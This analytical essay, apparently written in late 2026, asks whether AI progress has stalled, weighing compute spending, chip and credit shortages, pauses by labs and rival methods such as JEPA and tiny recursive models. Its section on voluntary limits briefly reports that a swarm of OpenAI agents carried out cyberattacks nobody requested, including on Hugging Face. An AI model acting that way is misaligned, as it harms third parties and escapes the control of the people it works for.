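GPT-5 followed in August and seemed to settle the matter. Earlier GPT models had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Until late 2024, labs typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could use these methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.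 The tenfold saving on pretraining is rough and varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that running the necessary experiments and fixing training problems would have taken more time than OpenAI could spare while Anthropic was ahead in coding.

Chips were also scarce. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. The next hundredfold step, a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, occupying around half the company's chips for about three months. Repeating that step every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic.

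These explanations lead to different predictions from the idea that scaling had reached its limit. If labs made smaller models because chips were scarce and reinforcement learning brought gains for little compute, larger pretraining runs should return once the chips arrived and those gains ran out, and the resulting models should be better. Epoch AI made this prediction in September 2025. By one estimate, labs could scale post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget would match that budget in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected the period of easy scaling to last not much more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

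In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply, which Pachocki partly attributed to computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows that GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index by mid-September. The forecast is technically still unresolved because OpenAI has not published GPT-6's training compute. But stronger pretraining followed by a new record is what Epoch AI's explanation implied, and it would have been surprising if pretraining had reached its limit in 2024.

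Larger training runs explain only part of the progress in 2026. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's models that year took under a tenth of the compute of the run that OpenAI could not afford in 2025. Better methods accounted for much of the improvement, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued since 2024 that they would.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, looked at two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Over that time, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. For example, Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B.

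Hooker argues that data and training methods determine how much performance a unit of compute yields. Removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data can substitute for a larger network. Later training steps, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, improve performance considerably with very little compute. Hooker's later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that many abilities improve irregularly with scale.

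The leaderboard results are weaker evidence on whether size still helps. In both pairs the small model is newer, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of better methods. The number of large models beaten by smaller ones would also rise if people submitted more large models. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of training compute, which grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about as much compute as one with 160 billion if it trains on 20 times as much text.

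A test for a ceiling would compare large and small models built at the same time with the same methods. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come close to meeting those conditions, and the model with the larger training run scored 10 points higher on AECI. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a small model may owe part of its performance to a large one that nobody outside the lab has seen. If large models had hit a ceiling, small ones would catch up and then both would stop improving. Between 2024 and 2026, small models improved quickly, but the best score among models of any size also kept rising.

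Hooker's evidence is much stronger on what a lab should do. If better data and methods let a small model easily beat last year's giant model, a sensible lab will often train the small one. Smaller training runs are then normal when progress is healthy, so they are poor evidence of a stall.

### Where the computing power goes

The training run that produces a named model is a small part of a lab's research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI had halved its spending on final runs and changed nothing else, its R&D compute spending would have fallen by less than 5%.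 In the year of GPT-5's smaller run, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion.

How a lab divides all its computing power between research and customers is a better measure of its strategy, provided one looks at amounts as well as shares. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for R&D and $1.8 billion on running models for customers, so research got about 74%. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Someone who looked only at the shares would have concluded that OpenAI was turning from research to selling.

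But OpenAI's stock of chips more than quadrupled, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Applying research's share for each year to the chips at the end of that year gives research about 280,000 in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many. Even with the high end of Epoch AI's range for 2024 and the low end for 2025, the number of chips for research still grew by about 75%.

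The spending figures for 2024 come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection. The figures also presumably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own products, which makes the share for customers look smaller than it was.

Anthropic's compute spending shifted the other way. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 44% of it in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Internal use includes Anthropic staff using Claude, so not all of this spending is on research in the usual sense. The same chips can also be used for both training and serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours.

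The share going to research fell at OpenAI in 2025 and rose at Anthropic over the following months, while both companies' models were improving quickly. The share alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether progress has stalled. The total amount going to research, which rose at both companies, is more informative.

### Which shifts would point to a stall

Between the middle of 2024 and the end of 2025, Anthropic failed to release a promised flagship, and OpenAI released a flagship under a lesser name and followed it with a smaller training run. During that period, frontier capabilities rose faster than in any earlier period Epoch AI has measured. One episode can't establish a base rate, but it suggests that these signals are common even when progress hasn't stalled. Suppose at least one leading lab shows one of them in 80% of stalls and 60% of other periods. The likelihood ratio is then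 1.33, so seeing such a signal would raise a 5% probability of a stall to 6.6%.

When a lab gives up much of its computing power, that may be evidence only about that lab. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data center of more than 220,000 GPUs, along with part of another, for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October, according to Epoch AI. The deals are not clearly an admission that scale doesn't work, even though Grok 4 had used an enormous amount of pretraining without clearly beating smaller rivals, because the tenants are other frontier labs. If nobody could still turn chips into better models, there should have been less competition for SpaceX's, although Anthropic may well be using many of them to serve customers.

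A lab's total research compute helps distinguish a change of method from a stall. If a lab loses faith in pretraining but finds that reinforcement learning works, it will move its chips from one to the other, and the total will keep growing. If pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all stopped producing gains, the lab would have no useful research to move its chips to, so it would serve more customers, rent the chips out or cancel its orders. For several competing labs to do this at once, each would have to decide separately that no form of scaling was worth the money.

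One test of this could be whether at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had less computing power for research and training in December 2027 than in December 2026. The test would measure computing power in H100 equivalents, using company accounts and Epoch AI's estimates as of 30 September 2028. Google DeepMind would be the hardest to judge because Epoch AI's estimate of its total computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s and doesn't separate research from serving customers, so only a large fall would be visible. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, its quarterly accounts could show a fall within months.

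Such a joint retreat might occur in only 30% of stalls, since labs can keep spending for a long time on something that has stopped working. If it occurred in 1% of other periods, the likelihood ratio would be 30, enough to raise a 5% probability of a stall to about 61%. These figures are guesses, and the 1% matters most. A credit squeeze or an agreed limit could also make several labs cut back together. If such causes raised the 1% to 3%, the same retreat would raise the probability of a stall to only about 34%.

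There was no sign of a retreat by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Using the same guesses as before, the absence of a retreat lowers a 5% probability of a stall to about 3.6%.

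## Slowdowns caused by chips, money or policy

A lab could slow down because it can't get enough chips, because investors stop paying for them, or because it has agreed to hold back. In each case the method would still work, but the scores might look the same as if the method had failed.

Suppose a capability index rises 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fourfold a year. A fourfold increase is about 0.6 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so the index rises 12 points a year. If a chip shortage slows compute growth to a doubling each year, the index rises 6 points a year. The same happens if compute keeps growing fourfold but each tenfold increase adds only 10 points. Progress has stalled in both cases, but more chips would restore the old pace only if a shortage had caused the stall.

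### Chips and power

The world's AI computing capacity grew 1,000-fold between the beginning of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or about fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Some of this growth was possible because factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch to AI chips. They can make that switch only once, so further growth increasingly depends on building new factories, data centers and power supplies.

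New hardware also takes years to reach the labs in quantity. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicts that companies will install most of these systems only in 2029. Until then, OpenAI might be able to train a larger flagship model than it can serve to all its users. The public would then see slower progress than the company's own researchers do.

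A shortage of computing capacity can even make a released model perform worse. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic had frequent outages in early 2026, and that its botched attempts to free up capacity made its programming agent, Claude Code, less capable at least three times. Users could easily have blamed the model for these declines.

Chip prices should rise if labs want more chips than they can get, and eventually fall if more chips no longer improve models. The rental price of a running chip is better evidence than the purchase price, because a power shortage can leave new chips idle. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that companies renting out chips said in November 2026 that customers were lined up for years. This suggests scarcity, but it is weak evidence that larger training runs still improve models, because some of those customers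 only want to run existing ones.

### Money

Five companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centers, chips and other capital investments in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, all five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investments than their operations brought in.

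The large cloud companies are borrowing to cover the difference. The Bank of England estimates that they will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It estimates their total AI-related financial exposure at more than $4 trillion (Business Standard, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026).

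In November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Microsoft's ties to OpenAI are an example of a circular arrangement. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and also took in $10 billion from it in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue (*Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026)). If OpenAI got into difficulty, Microsoft would lose both as an owner and as a supplier.

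Lenders had already become more cautious. Global AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that by 25 November investors were demanding a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

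A lab that loses its investors' funding would probably cut research before it cut service to customers. Suppose a lab spends $30 billion a year on computing, $12 billion to serve customers and $18 billion on research. Customers cover $20 billion and investors cover the other $10 billion. If the investors leave, the lab has to save $10 billion, and it can't save much on serving customers without losing revenue. Spending on research computing falls from $18 billion to $8 billion, or by 56%, even though each dollar of research achieves as much as before.

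Long contracts would delay such a cut. OpenAI has reportedly secured about $750 billion of computing capacity from several suppliers, but it must be able to pay for it. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 7% overnight.

Even a false rumor that models had stopped improving could cause a financial squeeze if people believed it. The Bank of England warns that the cloud companies' borrowing could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of future AI revenue. If a rumor did this, lenders would charge more, developers would cancel data centers, and labs would train their next models with less compute than planned. Those models' disappointing results would then seem to confirm the rumor.

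Falling share prices are poor evidence of a technical limit. On 20 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.3% and the S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its October high, but neither of two news reports on the falls mentions such a limit. CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026) mentions worries about spending, data center construction and rules on chip exports. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* adds the midterm elections, in which candidates who wanted to slow data center construction won seats, and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive.

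AI shares have sometimes fallen after good technical news. When Google Research released a way to run models with far less memory, investors sold memory-chip stocks, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Moonshot AI's cheap Kimi K3 model caused another fall in July. Investors were worried about companies that sell AI hardware and services, whose profits can fall when AI gets better or cheaper.

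The large cloud companies had not yet cut spending. But PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey thought at least one of these companies would announce a cut within six months. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget, but that survey ran between May and July, before the autumn sell-off.

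### Voluntary and legal limits

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, though he added that "progress will still seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including some on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

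The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown and China responded with hostility, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

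Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if its safety work was not ready. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

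A single delay of six weeks would hardly show in the data. If the frontier rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress amounts to about 1.6 points, which is close to the normal scatter. Repeated delays matter more. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to improve the next generation, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability. If a lab produces a new generation every six months and makes no progress toward the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow it by 7%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 25% to 33%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

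Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes a different kind of limit, in which labs would agree on a level of pretraining loss, or of another measure they can all track, and go beyond it only after meeting a specific safety requirement. Hindustan Times notes that different labs' losses may be hard to compare. If labs adopted such a limit, their loss curves would flatten close to the agreed level. A technical limit would be unlikely to stop several labs at that point.

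Governments can also keep a finished model from the public. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) mentions that the US government had Claude Fable 5 pulled in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk reports and audits would have much force, because a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little. A new rule can therefore explain a slowdown only if the labs are following it.

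Elon Musk expects research to continue at its usual speed while companies withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If every leading lab kept up its research but withheld new abilities for a year, the best public score would stay flat and then jump when releases resumed.

A lab that had run out of ideas could also present its delay as a safety measure. That doesn't seem to be what happened at Anthropic, whose internal models were still improving in November. A similar announcement would be more suspicious if the lab's internal scores had been flat for months beforehand, which outside evaluators could check.

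### Patterns that separate the causes

| Cause of the slowdown | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Total compute | Gap between internal and public models | Rental price of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The method reaches its limit | Falls | Keeps growing at first, then levels off | Narrows, as labs have little better in reserve | Falls once labs need fewer chips |
| Chips or power run short | Unchanged | Grows more slowly | May widen if labs can't serve their largest models | Rises |
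| Money runs short | Unchanged | Grows more slowly or falls | Little change | Falls |
| Labs or governments limit training | Unchanged | Keeps growing, but training gets less | Narrows if releases continue | Steady or falling |
| Labs or governments limit releases | Unchanged inside the lab | Keeps growing | Widens | Little change |

The gain per tenfold increase in compute is the best way to tell a limit of the method from the other causes, but it is the hardest for outsiders to measure. It can also mislead, because a lab short of chips runs fewer experiments and so finds fewer improvements to its methods. Its next large model might then gain less from a tenfold increase in compute than earlier models did, even though scaling itself worked as well as before. A fairer test is to keep the method fixed and check whether the large model reaches the loss that the lab predicted from smaller ones.

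Chip prices are easier to observe but harder to interpret, because they fall both when the method stops working and when money runs out. The order of events can help distinguish the two. If the method fails, models should disappoint while compute is still growing quickly, whereas if money runs out, cuts in compute should come first. Prices can also fall because better chips have made the old ones less attractive, or hold steady because a chip shortage and a credit squeeze offset each other.

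In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored about 7 AECI points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which provides a starting point for tracking the gap between internal and public models. If Anthropic's public scores were flat at the end of 2027 and the gap had grown to 15 points or more, withheld models would explain the flat scores much better than a technical limit would. If its internal scores were flat too, restrictions on release could not be the main cause.

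### Whether AI can make up for the shortages

If AI could speed up its own development enough, a shortage of chips or money would matter much less. But Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that impressive measured gains in AI's abilities bring sharply diminishing returns and that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and labs may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

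A simplified calculation shows what the strength of the loop means. Suppose one unit of progress speeds up research enough to bring $r$ further units, each of which brings another $r$, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The loop sustains itself only if $r$ is at least 1. If it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1, $r$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened without it.

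Amodei had argued two weeks earlier that self-improvement was already the main reason for faster progress, and that it could outrun people's ability to control AI if left unchecked. Pachocki has since warned that AI could make a series of breakthroughs as soon as 2027. Both run research at leading labs and can see evidence that Naam cannot, but both are arguing for limits that would be less urgent if self-improvement were weak.

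METR's estimate for Anthropic falls between the two positions. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simplified calculation, that puts $r$ at about 0.42, at least twice the value from Naam's figure but still well below 1. The difference may arise partly because METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, while Naam gives more weight to the messy work of real research. Naam himself says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

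A chip shortage would test how strong the loop is. In the invented example at the start, the index should rise only 6 points a year after growth in compute drops from fourfold to twofold. If it kept rising by nearly 12 points, and the labs weren't spending more on each answer, better methods would be making up for the missing chips. To judge the loop's strength, we would then need to know how much of the work on those methods AI had done.

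## Breakthroughs from approaches other than language models

Skeptics watch for breakthroughs from rival approaches because these would help distinguish a limit on language models from a shortage of chips or money. A shortage would slow every method that needs a lot of computing power. If language models had reached a limit, other methods should start to succeed at tasks that language models can't do.

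A breakthrough from another approach is weaker evidence of a stall than it looks, because a rival that overtook language models at something important would be progress at the frontier. It would suggest that the labs' present method had reached its limit, but it would also make a long stall in AI less likely. Language models could also reach their limit years before anyone has a working replacement, so progress could stall without any such breakthrough.

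Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes two reasons researchers are looking for an alternative to language models. Some think the structure of a language model can never represent the world as people do. Others blame the training, because a language model learns from text instead of experience and its weights stay fixed once training ends. The article also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

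### World models

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes, which a machine can use to predict the results of actions before taking them. LeCun's version is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In a robot, an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers that describes the scene. A predictor takes that description and a proposed movement, and predicts the description of the next moment. It doesn't predict pixels, so it can ignore details such as the wood grain of a table.

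To give the robot a task, somebody shows it a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns the picture into a target description $z_{\text{goal}}$, and the robot looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \lVert \hat z_H(a_1,\dots,a_H) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the predicted description after all $H$ actions, and the bars denote the sum of the differences between the two lists of numbers. The robot samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an earlier JEPA model needed about 16 seconds to plan each action this way, while a comparable system that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes.

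The largest test so far comes from Meta, LeCun's former employer. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed a scaling law in training compute $C$:

$$L(C) = A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C} + E$$

$E$ is a floor, as in the formula for pretraining loss, and the term with $\gamma$ lets the curve bend on a logarithmic plot, where an ordinary power law would be straight. Only models trained with more than 10²² FLOP could solve simulated tasks that involved interacting with objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

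RoboJEPA, an alternative to scaled-up language models, also depends on scaling. The study mainly compares RoboJEPA models of different sizes, so it provides good evidence that the method improves with compute but doesn't show that it beats a language model.

LeCun's world-model company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion when it was less than three months old, from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office (Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026)). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, co-founded another world-model company, World Labs, in 2024. CNIL's *From language models to world models* quotes her calling spatial intelligence "the next frontier of AI". Investment in these companies reflects what their backers expect and is not itself evidence of a breakthrough.

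### Reinforcement learning from experience

Language-model labs already use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a network that has first absorbed a huge amount of human writing. The rival idea is to learn mostly or entirely by trial and error. One of the basic methods, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, is temporal-difference learning. The machine keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how well things will go from each situation $s$. After every step it compares that estimate with what it has just found out:

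$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the new situation, $\gamma$ discounts future rewards and $\eta$ sets the learning speed. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50% in one position and 80% one move later. With no reward yet, no discounting and a learning speed of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 53%, without anyone having to label that position as good.

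Driving is the most important domain where a system that learns from experience outperforms language models. Waymo's driverless cars carry passengers, while language models can't drive at all, according to Transformer. But Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation, which amounts to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. It did not learn as quickly as advocates of the approach hope such systems will.

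### Small networks and symbolic programs

Abstract puzzles allow a closer comparison, because very different systems can take the same test. The best-known series is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet devised. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

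The Tiny Recursive Model is a network with only 7 million parameters. It holds a question $x$, a current answer $y$ and a private working state $z$, and it improves the last two in turn:

$$z \leftarrow f(x+y+z)\ \text{ several times, then }\ y \leftarrow f(y+z)$$

A tiny recursive model runs a small network in a loop many times, so the network can do a long computation. The model sometimes gets stuck on a wrong answer. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) ran 100 copies of the model on each puzzle with random noise added to the working state, then chose among the answers using a part of the network that estimates correctness. This raised accuracy from 62.6% to 91.2% on a set of pencil puzzles such as sudoku.

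The best single language model in the comparison scored 34.7%, and only 55.1% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of seven language models. The percentages imply a set of just 49 puzzles, but the small network's lead is far too wide to be luck. A more serious problem is that the small network had trained on thousands of puzzles of the same types, while the language models, which dated from early 2026, may or may not have trained on similar ones.

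Training on the puzzles explains only part of the result, because the recursion clearly helps too. A conventional network of 27 million parameters, trained on the same data but answering in one pass, got only 2%. Language models get some of the benefit of recursion when they write out intermediate steps.

Neurosymbolic systems join neural networks to explicit rules or programs. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger first tried leaving out the neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, and scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combining it with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest gave 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The winning system had scored 24.03% in 2025, so the symbolic part probably helped.

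Two conventional networks of about the same size, both trained from scratch, suggest how far small models can go. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that one, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes another that scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Tiny Recursive Model's ARC scores come from the contest organizers, ARC Prize (2025).

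| System | Test | Score | Leading language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Recursive Model with noise | Pencil puzzles | 91.2% | 34.7% (early 2026) |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-1 | 45% | 97.5% |
| Cognizant's small network | ARC-AGI-1 | about 76% | 97.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 8% | 90.4% |
| AlexNot, purely symbolic | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% | 90.4% |
| AlexNot with a neural system | ARC-AGI-2 | 31.53% | 90.4% |
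| RoboJEPA | Robot handling tasks | Improves with size | No common test |

Some of the ARC scores come from public puzzles and others from hidden ones, so small differences mean nothing, but the gaps here are large. The real advantage of the rival approaches is their lower cost, which matters commercially but doesn't imply that language models are near a limit.

### How quickly language models respond

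A rival approach's lead over language models may not last, and ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how fast language models can close a gap. The test consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a capable human. If the human needs 10 and the model needs 100, the model gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

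The failures seemed to support LeCun. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to see that it should aim the container and paint the target picture. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that this was the most common kind of error in 160 runs, with models understanding what individual actions did but failing to build a working model of the game.

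Scores then rose very quickly. The last column below covers runs where the developer's own software keeps the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model, in order of testing | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

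Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 came only three months after GPT-5.5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra turned each game into compact notes that tracked objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. With the memory features, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. So a language model had started building world models out of text, which its predecessors couldn't do about half a year earlier.

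Some of that gain may be specific to ARC-AGI-3. Developers had seen the format by the time they trained Opus 5, and the model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private collection of similar puzzle games. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Still, a claim made in April that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong by autumn.

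### A strict test

A single victory on a single benchmark is too common to count for much. A useful test should require the same task on both sides, comparable data and compute, a lead that survives a response, and success in more than one domain. For example:

> By 31 December 2028, will one method have beaten the best language model by at least 10 percentage points in two unrelated domains? No part of the winning systems may be pretrained on general text. In each domain, both sides must take the same test, and a language model must have been further trained on the winning system's task data, using at least as much compute as that system. The lead must still stand a year after the winning system's result appeared. Only published results count, and a domain in which nobody makes this comparison is excluded.

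The language model may use any general feature that its developer offers to all customers, but not software written for the test. Chollet made much the same distinction after OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which was 7.8% or 38.3% depending on the setup (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Without such a rule, the choice of software settings could determine whether a rival was ahead.

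The noisy version of the Tiny Recursive Model comes closest to passing. It leads by 56.5 points, but its one-year period doesn't end until May 2027, the language models were given no training on the puzzles for the comparison, and it has won in only one domain.

### Where the test breaks

In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialized system, won by a wide margin in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. No general language model of the time could do anything comparable. GPT-3 had come out earlier that year, and language models have improved enormously since. If Waymo's lead in driving also counts, specialized systems have held lasting leads in two important domains over the same period.

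This is why the test requires one method to win in both domains. Neither AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, nor Waymo's driving software can do the other's task, so their successes show that a well-designed specialized system can beat a general one, as chess programs showed decades ago. Even the single-method requirement depends on how a judge defines "method". AlphaFold 2 relied heavily on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind large language models. Under a broad enough definition, almost all of modern AI could count as one method.

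A harder problem is that labs absorb good ideas. Users first typed "think step by step" into their prompts, and labs later built the technique into reasoning models. Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-2. In late 2025 a company called Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by wrapping the model in a loop that generates, checks and improves its answers. ARC Prize expected labs to build such loops into their own products. By July 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 90.4% without outside help, though Anthropic hasn't explained how much of the gain came from a method like Poetiq's.

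Robotics researchers are already building JEPA into systems based on language models. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists systems that add JEPA prediction to a pretrained vision-language model, or that start the JEPA predictor from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen language model. *V-JEPA Policy* itself trains its predictor from scratch, so a purer version of the approach is still being developed. *La-JEPA* (2026) gives one reason to want a purer version: a vision-language model has to run billions of parameters for every decision the robot makes.

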